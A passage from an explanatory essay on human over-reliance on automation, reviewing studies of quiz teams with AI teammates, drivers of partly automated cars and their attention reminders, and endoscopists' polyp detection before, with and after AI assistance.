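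A high score doesn't necessarily mean over-reliance either. When participants answered ten questions about their own code after the programming task, those with higher scores generally understood it less well. But one group with moderate to high scores understood it well, and they had been using the AI to learn about an unfamiliar kind of programming. An employer would need a test of understanding as well as a log to distinguish this kind of learning from over-reliance.

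### Experts who trusted the machine too little

Some people rely too little on AI advice. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with 16 AI agents. On one kind of question, the human players agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates with explanations and confidence ratings, and could revise their own. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct AI answer. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion 1.7% of the time.

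Agreement from one of the two AI teammates made players more likely to stick with a wrong first answer, and under-reliance rose to 64.5%. When humans and AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was barely better than chance at indicating who was right.

This order, with the human answering first, also reduced over-reliance in Swaroop's experiment. The tournament included another decision, closer to letting a coding agent run without approval prompts. On some questions, an AI teammate could answer for the team before anyone had seen its answer, unless the team had muted it. Over-reliance was the more common error here, with teams muting the AI too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%, though the early mistakes were larger.

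The best moment to mute was when a player with perfect knowledge of the questions and of how each AI would behave would have done so. Real teams had to see an unfamiliar AI make some mistakes before they could know it was unreliable, so part of the delay was unavoidable. Eight of the nine teams still scored more by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on.

Teams' errors on the questions with revisable answers also fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. Gor and colleagues treat this as a sign that people learn to work with AI, which contradicts the idea that use always makes people less careful. But better calibration may not explain all of the improvement. Teams chose new AI teammates before each round, so they could learn to pick the stronger ones. The tournament also ended with knockout rounds, without the weaker teams. If the later figures include those rounds,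 some of the improvement would appear even if no team had learned anything.

Quiz players also have unusually good conditions for learning. They find out at once whether an answer was right, and these AI agents, which were 30% to 80% accurate, made enough mistakes to learn from. One agent confidently answered "Willy Wonka" when the correct answer was "Christ", and its team immediately asked to mute it. Marta's software is wrong once in a hundred transfers, and she may not hear about the error for weeks. Experience could make her faster without teaching her which verdicts to doubt.

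### What a log leaves out

A log can show whether people paste text unread or edit it, whether they look at the task before the advice, and whether they ever ask for an alternative, but not why they accepted the advice. Marta might keep a customer's history open for thirty seconds while thinking about something else. She might approve another transfer in two seconds, with good reason, because she recognises a regular payment to a landlord. A rule that treats quick approvals as careless and slow ones as careful would misjudge both.

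The same problem affects the analysts. Suppose two of them read the agent's case for measuring yield per hectare, pause for a minute and agree. One has compared that measure with yield per unit of cost and found the agent's argument convincing, while the other never thought of an alternative. Their clicks and choices are the same, and so are their written explanations if both repeat the agent's argument.

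Varying the quality of the advice can help to identify people who accept it for its reasons, because they should accept it less often when the reasons are bad. If Marta accepts 90% of correct verdicts and 30% of wrong ones, her decisions depend on something in the case. If she accepts 90% and 85%, her decisions hardly depend on the case, although she may be thinking hard and be unable to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. In the face-matching experiment, participants who had guessed at first followed the system about equally often whether it was right or wrong.

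For choices with no wrong answer, researchers could randomise both the option the agent favours and the strength of its argument. An analyst who is merely going along with the agent should follow a weak argument as readily as a strong one. A short session would still reveal more about the group than about any one person. With four two-option choices, an analyst who ignored the agent completely would have a one in sixteen chance of agreeing with it every time.

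## Drivers of partly automated cars

Researchers can learn more about individuals by recording them for weeks, as they have done with drivers of partly automated cars. On suitable roads, such a car stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must still watch the road and take over within seconds if something goes wrong. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (fully self-driving).

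Marta is short of time on every transfer, whereas a driver of a partly automated car may have almost nothing to do for an hour and then have two seconds to act.

### Four weeks in the same car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to volunteers for four weeks and filmed them. The first account, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), covered 20 people. Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but doesn't steer. The other ten drove a Volvo S90 that had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which also steers the car.

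IIHS later found errors in the coding of the Volvo videos. It recoded them and dropped the Evoque data, which had not gone through the same checks. The published analysis, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), therefore covers only the ten Volvo drivers. It reports that they became more likely to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel the longer they used Pilot Assist. With cruise control alone, they were no more distracted than in manual driving.

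In its correction, IIHS says the drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start. That figure probably compares Pilot Assist with manual driving, as the original figure of 12 did. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same ten drivers as group A, alongside two later groups. In the last two weeks, group A's odds of driving hands-free with Pilot Assist were 17 times the odds in manual driving, but about ten times the odds with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks.

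The table compares the first two weeks with the last two. "Distracted" means doing something else with hands and eyes, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

| Group | Distracted, manual driving | Distracted, Pilot Assist | Both hands off, Pilot Assist | Hours of Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% → 16.8% | 5.7% → 18.8% | 0.5% → 6.2% | 1.6 → 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% → 9.6% | 7.4% → 24.7% | 0.1% → 0.0% | 2.4 → 0.6 |
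| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% → 18.7% | 31.8% → 33.7% | 1.5% → 2.0% | 18.0 → 7.9 |

The large multiples are based on very little driving. In the usable footage from the last two weeks, group A drove with Pilot Assist for a total of about an hour, so 6.2% of that time is less than four minutes. Group B's total was about 36 minutes, and its increase came from eating, grooming and similar tasks, so a few long meals could account for much of it. The 95% confidence interval for the 17-fold difference is 3 to 88. Distraction probably rose in both groups, but the study can't establish by how much.

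Some of the rise may also reflect which drivers kept using the system, as with the coding agents. Reagan and colleagues suspect that some drivers tried Pilot Assist cautiously and then stopped using it.

Group C was distracted for nearly a third of its time with Pilot Assist from the beginning, and this didn't change significantly. These drivers spent more time on highways, their training had emphasised the system's benefits, and Volvo had updated the software twice since group A's trial. The study can't separate these possible explanations. The published version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), suggests that people who drive a lot on roads where the system works well may relax sooner. Group C's attention could have dropped within the first few trips and then stayed level, which a comparison of two-week blocks would miss. Checking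 for a decline from the first two weeks would therefore not have flagged group C, even though it was the most distracted group.

### Eyes, hands and takeovers

Drivers' attention can also change within seconds of switching the automation on. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, Alberto Morando and colleagues studied 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. As soon as the drivers engaged Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, they looked down and at the central screen more, and hands-free driving rose by 32%. The drivers may have learned over months what they could get away with, but on any given trip the change was abrupt.

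The moments when the automation stops matter more for safety. Fourteen people each drove a Cadillac with a hands-free system for a month. The car initiated 265 disengagements in total, mostly in daylight and on dry roads. Drivers took 2.4 seconds to resume steering if their hands were off the wheel and 1.8 seconds if at least one hand was on it. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 17 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. The Cadillac kept steering until the driver did, which made this delay less dangerous.

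Most drivers had a hand on the wheel within 1.5 seconds of the takeover request, but their gaze began to return to the road only after about six seconds. They spent less time looking at the road in the ten seconds after the request (69%) than in the ten seconds before it (80%) because they were checking the instruments, presumably to find out what had happened. A takeover time based on hands alone would therefore make these drivers look ready well before they were.

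Takeover time could in principle serve as a behavioural indicator for individual drivers, because the Cadillac disengaged often, about once every 21 miles. But the number of disengagements per driver ranged from none to 52, and the analysis didn't test whether the same people became slower over the month. Drivers' responses to routine disengagements may also be a poor guide to how they respond in emergencies. Reagan and colleagues cite an experiment by Schwarz and others in which drivers busy with another task did not recover from an unexpected automation failure, even though the researchers had told them to watch for one.

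### What attention reminders teach

Most partly automated cars try to keep drivers attentive with reminders. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how 14 people new to partial automation responded to these reminders during a month with a Tesla Model 3. The car used small turning forces on the steering wheel to infer that the driver's hands were on it. If it detected none for a while, it displayed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver ignored these, a tone followed, usually after about 15 seconds. If the driver still didn't respond, the car eventually sounded a continuous alarm, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

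The drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. The estimated rates per 1,000 miles changed as follows:

| Week | Stopped at the first stage | Escalated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

Drivers triggered more reminders but let fewer escalate. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people learned how long they could do something else before the car did anything unpleasant. First-stage reminders hardly increased between weeks three and four, which would be consistent with drivers having nearly completed a one-time adjustment, but a month is too short to be sure. One person had 12 of the 16 lockouts, so they are weak evidence about drivers in general.

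First-stage reminders became about 0.4 seconds shorter over time, and the study's abstract describes drivers as responding faster. However, drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back in both the first week and the last, but by week four they let go again about 1.1 seconds sooner.

Around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between weeks one and four. Time looking at phones, passengers and other things away from the road rose by 9 points, but time looking at the car's display fell by 8, so time looking at the road must have stayed about the same. The researchers examined only the moments around reminders, so they didn't measure how attention changed over whole trips.

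The hands-on-wheel signal was a poor measure of attention. In about half of the first-stage cases with usable video, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel shortly before the reminder. A resting hand may not turn the wheel enough for the sensor to register it. A careful driver could get a reminder, and someone reading a phone could avoid one by tugging the wheel now and then.

The reminders also made wheel movement a worse sign of attention. A driver who is steering moves the wheel, so at first a small movement is some evidence that the person is paying attention. But the reminder stops as soon as the wheel moves, wherever the driver is looking, and drivers who learn this can nudge the wheel from habit while thinking about something else. The drivers ended 66% of reminders by nudging the wheel, occasionally with a knee, and 14% by turning a scroll button on it. IIHS president David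 Harkey warned in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that people will do this if a car trains them to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

The first-stage reminder drew drivers' eyes off the road because it appeared on the central display. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before the reminder, 56% during it and 74% afterwards.

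The escalating alarms did help somewhat by making long periods of inattention rarer. Whether many short lapses are safer than a few long ones depends on how long each lasts and what is happening on the road, which the study didn't measure.

### Would drivers have done the same without automation?

People may relax as they get used to a borrowed car, whether or not it steers itself. To separate this effect from that of automation, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, gave 30 new users one of five models for six to eight weeks of commuting. On one randomly chosen day a week, the drivers were not supposed to use the automation. The researchers compared video from that day with video from a day of similar weather when drivers could choose whether to use it. Tape on the screens of the people who coded behaviour hid whether the automation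 was on.

The weekly day without automation matters because drivers otherwise choose when to switch it on. Cooper's drivers used it less in heavy traffic, bad weather and other demanding conditions, when most people would also put their phones down. They texted more and showed more signs of fatigue with the automation on than when they chose to drive manually. Neither difference was statistically significant when the comparison was with days they had been told not to use it, and the only increase was in listening to the radio. The Volvo study's comparisons with manual driving have the same weakness, because its drivers always chose the mode themselves.

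The drivers in Cooper's study handled their phones more as the weeks went by, but the increase was similar with and without automation. Texting was unusually rare in the first week, perhaps because people were still conscious of the cameras, and that low starting point alone could explain the rise in texting. Cooper and colleagues conclude that drivers adapted sensibly and did not over-rely on the system.

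That conclusion is a little too strong, because people who get used to glancing away while the car steers may do it on the manual day too. The comparison would then hide an effect of the automation. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, cite evidence of this from Miller and Boyle, whose drivers kept taking long glances off the road after they went back to driving without lane-keeping assistance. Ruling out this carryover would require a separate group who never had the automation. Cooper's drivers also triggered more system warnings over the weeks, as the Tesla drivers did.

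Steady use doesn't show steady attention either, because a driver can use the system as often in the last week as in the first but watch it much less. Cooper's drivers used the automation for over 70% of their highway driving throughout the study. *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022), a 12-week study that Cooper's team cites, also found stable use, at 57–63%.

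More direct tests of attention gave mixed results. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), drivers in an on-road experiment may have paid more attention when using partial automation than when driving manually. After at least six weeks of practice, they paid less attention with the automation on than they had at first, at least on the simpler road. Physiological measures of workload didn't show the same pattern.

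None of these studies tested whether drivers had lost skill. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 60 Australian drivers, some of whom described losing confidence or ability, especially in parking. One said his wife could no longer reverse-park properly when a garage lent her a car without a rear-view camera. These are drivers' accounts, mostly about parking aids rather than automated steering, so they are weak evidence of whether a driver could still handle an emergency on a highway.

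### Why crashes are a poor guide

IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes in BMW and Nissan cars. Harkey compared it to "power windows or heated seats" (CollisionWeek, 2024). Even if partial automation makes drivers dangerously inattentive, this might not show up in crash rates because, as with the improvement in Marta's software, a system that steers well might prevent about as many crashes as the extra distraction causes.

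The records are also not detailed enough to separate those effects. IIHS notes that the insurance claims didn't show whether the automation was on or what kind of road the car was using. Police-reported crashes from 17 states let the researchers compare crashes by road type, but didn't show whether the driver was using the system. Legal Scoops' *New study finds little evidence that partial driving automation prevents crashes* reports that some crash rates differed even where drivers were unlikely to have the automation on, which suggests that something else about the cars or their owners was responsible. Police reports also don't reliably record distraction. In August 2026, IIHS reported that police usually fail to note when a driver was using a phone.

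Even perfect records would contain too few crashes to reveal a change in one person. Suppose a driver using automation crashes once every 500,000 miles on average, and growing inattention doubles that rate. By the earlier formula, adapted to counts, detecting the change would take about 12 million miles of driving before it and another 12 million after. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year with automation would need about 1,200 years for each period. By the same formula, detecting the rise in first-stage reminders from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles would take about 1,000 miles per period. The true figure is higher because reminders come in clusters, but a regular commuter could still reach it within months. However, a reminder is only indirect evidence of danger.

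Investigations of individual crashes can show what the driver was doing. IIHS said in 2020 that every investigation it had seen of a fatal crash involving partial automation had found driver disengagement to be a major factor. But like the AI Incident Database, these investigations leave out trips on which equally distracted drivers did not crash.

### Rules for driver monitoring

Regulators have moved towards requiring cars to monitor drivers' eyes as well as their hands. The EU's General Safety Regulation requires new car models from July 2024, and all new cars from July 2026, to have a system that warns distracted drivers. UN Regulation No. 171, which entered into force in September 2024, covers driver-assistance systems that both steer and control speed. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is still engaged.

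US regulators had done less by 2024. That year, Mueller and colleagues described the federal guidance on how driver-assistance systems should communicate with drivers as almost a decade out of date, though the road-safety agency was collecting data on how well existing safeguards worked. IIHS had begun to rate the safeguards, which put pressure on manufacturers, but its ratings have no legal force.

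InsuranceNewsNet's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* describes the tests, in which engineers cover the camera, obscure the driver's face, and have the driver look down and let go of the wheel. In hands-free cars, the driver also holds a phone-sized foam block. The tests make it harder for a manufacturer to get a good rating with a system that a tug on the wheel can satisfy.

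A camera monitors drivers better than a torque sensor because a driver reading a phone can't easily appear to be watching the road. But as Mueller and colleagues point out, people can look at the road while thinking about something else, and no system on the market can detect that. They suggest that a car could instead adapt to its driver's record, including how often reminders start, how far they escalate and what the driver does afterwards. A driver who kept letting go of the wheel a second after each reminder might then get the next one sooner. They call the idea speculative and did not test it.

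## Endoscopists who use AI to find polyps

Nobody measured how well Cooper's drivers handled the car on their weekly day without automation. Endoscopy clinics come closer to such a test, because they already record what their doctors find, and some use AI only on certain days.

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the colon and inspects the lining while slowly pulling it back. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop colorectal cancer later. Computer-aided detection is software that analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

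Doctors generally find more polyps while the software is on. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals found a benefit for doctors of every skill level.

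Researchers can use procedures done without AI to test, imperfectly, how well doctors find polyps on their own. Nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so the detection rate doesn't show what share of those patients the doctors identified. The rate can fall because doctors miss more adenomas or because fewer patients have them.

### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that began using detection software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The software then switched on automatically for some dates and off for others. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in roughly the three months before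 the software arrived with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after it arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were alike in both periods, the doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

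The doctors don't seem to have missed more of the most dangerous growths. They found an average of 0.06 advanced adenomas per procedure in both periods, and six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, points out that cancers and large polyps are easier to see.

### Other explanations for the fall

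The patients in the two periods differed slightly. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and detection is much more common in patients over 60 (35.6%) than in younger ones (14.8%). A drop of five percentage points in the share of patients over 60 would by itself lower the detection rate by about one point. But the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, and men have more adenomas, so the two changes roughly cancel out. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. The adjustment can't correct for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

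Zhou also notes that the paper doesn't make clear whether all the later patients without AI were randomly assigned. The automatic switching probably kept doctors from saving difficult patients for days with AI. But even perfect randomisation would only make the later patients with and without AI comparable to each other, and wouldn't make the winter's patients resemble the autumn's.

One reason to think the patients differed between the two periods is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients with symptoms or other medical reasons from the waiting list. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that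 doctors may have been more rushed or tired. That is possible, but the study counted only diagnostic procedures. Before January the same clinics were also doing screening colonoscopies, so a doctor's total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic procedures, or not at all.

In the later procedures with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of cases, which is also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived, although this difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or working conditions would be expected to lower the later rates both with and without AI. So would deskilling, if the software made up for only part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that, if deskilling occurred, randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had made doctors in the comparison group worse at finding adenomas without it. Zhou replies that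 one would have to check in each trial whether those doctors had used AI at all.

Siddique emphasises that the best performers declined the most. Detection fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at the clinic with the highest initial rate, and by less than one percentage point at the clinic with the lowest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the best clinic may have declined most because a clinic that has had an unusually good few months will tend to look worse in the next few, even if nothing there changes. But that doesn't explain why the rate fell at all four clinics.

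Clinics that had no AI over the same months would have made a better comparison. If their detection rates had also fallen by six points that winter, the software could not be responsible for the drop. Without such a group, the result is suggestive at best. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) rates such evidence as a "signal", the label for findings from single studies or from designs open to confounding. In a reply to letters about the colonoscopy study, three of its authors say they meant it to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

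### A Norwegian trial with the AI taken away

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 procedures in each phase. The six experienced doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the seven inexperienced ones between 100 and 1,000. (Yuichi Mori is an author of both the Polish and the Norwegian papers.)

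The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while the AI was on. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

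The trial had a good chance of detecting a six-point fall among experienced doctors, the size of the fall in the Polish study. By the formula used earlier, detecting such a fall from 28.3% takes about 820 procedures per phase, and the experienced group did more than 1,000 in each. The group's confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two and a half. It narrowly excludes a six-point fall but not a four-point one, which would still matter to patients. The Polish interval includes falls as small as 1.6 points, so the true effect could be the same in both countries. If it is, a rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that chance would produce a gap this large between the two studies about 7% of the time.

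The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors seem to have missed mainly less advanced adenomas, many of which may have been smaller than 5 millimetres. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps that small, so a similar decline in Norway could have gone largely unrecorded. The Norwegian measure also depends on doctors' estimates of polyp size, which vary considerably between doctors.

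The experienced Norwegians may also have hardly relied on the software. Their detection rate didn't rise when it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them disliked it. Some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. If the experienced doctors ignored the software, they had no reason to lose skill by working with it. The inexperienced doctors did benefit from it, so they are a better test of reliance, but they were still learning. Their procedures after AI took place an average of 17 months later than those before it, and ordinary improvement over that time could hide a loss of skill.

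The timing may matter most. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might disappear after doctors stop using AI. The experienced doctors did an average of 174 procedures each in the last phase. If each of them had dropped by six points for the first 30 procedures and then recovered, the average for the phase would have fallen by only about one point. The observed drop was roughly that size, which is also consistent with no effect.

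### What happened to individual doctors

The Norwegian paper also lists every doctor's results. Among the experienced doctors, one fell from 36.1% to 28.5% and another rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, while the group average barely moved. The inexperienced group is stranger:

| Inexperienced doctor | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.9% of 96 | 17.6% of 17 |
| 2 | 46.2% of 104 | 37.2% of 94 |
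| 3 | 35.8% of 106 | 44.6% of 112 |
| 4 | 22.0% of 91 | 12.0% of 25 |
| 5 | 30.6% of 98 | 30.5% of 82 |
| 6 | 36.6% of 71 | 40.2% of 132 |
| 7 | 28.6% of 112 | 28.6% of 14 |

The group's overall rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but only two of the seven doctors improved. Those two did about a quarter of the group's procedures before AI and half of them afterwards, which pulled the overall rate up. If each doctor counts equally, the average falls from 31.8% to 30.1%. (The trial's statistical model allows for differences between doctors, and it finds almost no change.)

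No single row is good evidence that a doctor's skill changed. Pedersen and colleagues describe three of these doctors as deskilled and two as upskilled, and they label three experienced doctors as deskilled and three as upskilled. But even if nothing had changed, about half of the doctors would have done worse the second time by chance. Doctor 1's rate after AI comes from only 17 patients, three of whom had polyps. Even the experienced doctor whose rate fell by nearly eight points did only 216 procedures before AI and 260 after, and reliably detecting a fall of that size would take about 580 in each phase.

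The Polish average also hides differences among the 19 experienced endoscopists, and its six-point decline poorly describes what happened to most of them. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men's from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the women account for about two-thirds of the overall decline. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more. These five may have started from an unusually high rate, or they or their clinics may have differed in some other way.

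A hospital that wanted an early warning about one doctor would need the same 820 or so unassisted colonoscopies per period from that doctor alone.

### Three years in a Japanese hospital

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors for much longer in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. From 2021 to 2023, a hospital had detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms, and its doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers matched patients in the two kinds of room by age, sex and other characteristics, which left 2,356 in each group. An earlier report on the same study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), gives a detection rate of 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without.

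Okumura and colleagues used cumulative sums, which keep a running score, to see whether doctors' performance changed over time. If the target detection rate is 25%, each colonoscopy without an adenoma adds 0.25 to the score, and each one with an adenoma subtracts 0.75. The score stays roughly level for a doctor who is on target and drifts down for a better one. When the score is plotted, the slope of the line reflects the current detection rate, so a sudden loss of skill would turn the line upwards abruptly, while a gradual loss would bend it upwards slowly.

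In procedures without AI, doctors who had started with detection rates of at least 25% kept performing well, and those who had started lower showed no significant change. Okumura and colleagues conclude that unassisted detection did not decline. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study covered a single hospital and that the research team included developers of the software.

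The result is some evidence against a large, lasting decline, but it provides little information about how individuals changed. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53, so the analysis includes an average of about 44 unassisted procedures per doctor over three years. The researchers tested the score in blocks of 50. A running score can also keep looking good during a decline. Someone who drops from 40% to 30% is still above a 25% target, so the line keeps going down, only less steeply.

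Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, report from the same data that doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the patients examined without AI and only 16 in those examined with it. They suggest that the software may distract doctors from dangerous growths with trivial ones. If so, a rising detection rate could hide worse care, because a tiny adenoma counts the same as a large one. This would not be deskilling, since it would happen while the AI was on.

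Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so the software was unlikely to affect whether doctors saw them. The team thinks the patients probably differed in some way that the matching missed. This is plausible, but it weakens their study too, because patients who differed in cancer risk may also have differed in how many adenomas they had.

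Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of denominator. Henry and East also cite a higher rate of high-grade adenomas without AI, 4.6% against 3.0% according to the reply. Yet the counts are nearly the same, 79 and 72 in groups of equal size. The percentages are probably shares of all the growths found rather than of patients. Doctors found more small growths with AI, so the serious ones made up a smaller share. The gap in cancers remains when one counts patients, though with so few cases it could be partly chance.

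### Lost skill or less effort?

If the Polish fall was real and the AI caused it, the doctors might have become worse at recognising adenomas, or they might have been searching less carefully. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks a change of habits is possible. The doctors also had little exposure to the AI, averaging about 39 AI-assisted procedures each in the study's data, not counting those excluded at the start.

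A detection rate can't separate the two explanations. In a simple model,

f = v × r,

where f is the chance of finding an adenoma, v is the chance that the doctor looks at it and r is the chance of recognising it once seen. If a doctor looks at 80% of adenomas and recognises 90% of those, they find 72%. That figure could fall to 57% because the doctor now looks at only 63%, or because the doctor recognises only 71%. The hospital would see the same result either way, but more careful searching would fix the first problem at once, whereas the second would probably require practice.

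An unassisted test therefore measures different things depending on how the hospital runs it. If Marta's bank told her that the software would be off for an hour and that somebody would grade her decisions, she would presumably open every customer's history, and her score would show what she can do. If the software went down without warning on an ordinary day, her results would also reflect how hard she usually tries. The Polish data come from routine work, so they too reflect usual effort as well as skill. To isolate skill, researchers could show doctors recorded colonoscopies with known adenomas before and after months of AI use, and give them a good reason to concentrate. If the doctors did as well as before on the recordings but worse in the clinic, reduced effort would explain the decline better than lost skill.

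In a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a version of the second explanation that is more flattering to doctors. If the software reliably watches for polyps, doctors may focus less on finding them and more on exposing the whole lining and deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues call this skill reallocation. It is harmless while the software works, but becomes dangerous if a clinic doesn't maintain doctors' ability to work without it. The Polish study didn't measure whether doctors had become better at the other tasks, so the proposal is still a guess.

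Eye movements could show directly whether doctors search less with AI. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (2022), Troya, Fitting and colleagues asked 21 people, about half of them novices, to watch 29 short colonoscopy videos twice, three weeks apart, once with AI and once without. With AI, their eyes travelled a median of 233 centimetres instead of 249, about 6% less, and about 11% less in clips without polyps. Troya and colleagues suspect that people were waiting for the AI's box to appear.

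Budzyń and colleagues cite this as support for their interpretation, but it shows only what people do while the AI is on. It would explain the Polish result only if doctors kept searching less on days when the AI is off, much as Miller and Boyle's drivers kept taking long glances off the road without lane-keeping assistance. Although their eyes moved less with AI, people in the experiment found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps with or without it. They did mistake normal tissue for a polyp more often with AI. They also could not steer the camera, which is a large part of searching in a real colonoscopy.

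Where doctors look affects how often they find adenomas in real procedures. AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a trial that randomly assigned 400 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which an eye tracker gave the doctor feedback. The detection rate was 39.2% with ordinary colonoscopy and 53.3% with feedback. The doctors presumably did not become much better at recognising adenomas during the examination, so most of the 14-point gain probably came from how they searched. A change in how doctors search could therefore produce a six-point fall without any loss of skill.

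The equipment exists to test properly whether doctors search less widely after months of using AI. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* recorded where doctors were looking every 30 milliseconds during real examinations, excluding time spent observing and treating polyps. The test would compare similar recordings from before and after the months of AI use, all made with the software off. None of the studies of deskilling collected such recordings.

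Reduced effort seems the more likely explanation for whatever part of the Polish decline the AI caused, because the change was fast, the doctors were very experienced, and the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after the AI was permanently removed. But this evidence is indirect, and the Polish and Norwegian doctors may have relied on the software to very different degrees.

### How quickly it happened, and under what pressure

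No colonoscopy study shows that unassisted performance declines gradually. Budzyń and colleagues report one average for each three-month period, and the two averages are consistent with either a sudden or a gradual drop. Monthly figures would hardly help, because with about 216 unassisted procedures a month, each month's detection rate would have a margin of error of five or six percentage points, as large as the whole decline.

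A steady decline is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the numbers. If the rate had fallen in a straight line from 28.4%, it would have had to drop below 20% by early March to make the later period's average six points lower. A smaller drop would be enough if doctors had abruptly changed how they searched soon after the software arrived, or if the patients had changed.

The Norwegian trial compares three phases but doesn't track changes within each one. Of the three studies, only the Japanese one was long enough and used a suitable method to detect a slow decline across the group, and it showed none. If doctors lose skill over five or ten years of daily use, none of these studies could have detected it.

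The studies provide even less evidence about time pressure. None of them varied how long doctors had, whereas Rosbach's experiment gave pathologists a countdown. The obvious measure of hurrying is withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the colon while pulling the colonoscope back. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on it, so they can't say whether the Polish doctors rushed when the number of diagnostic patients rose.

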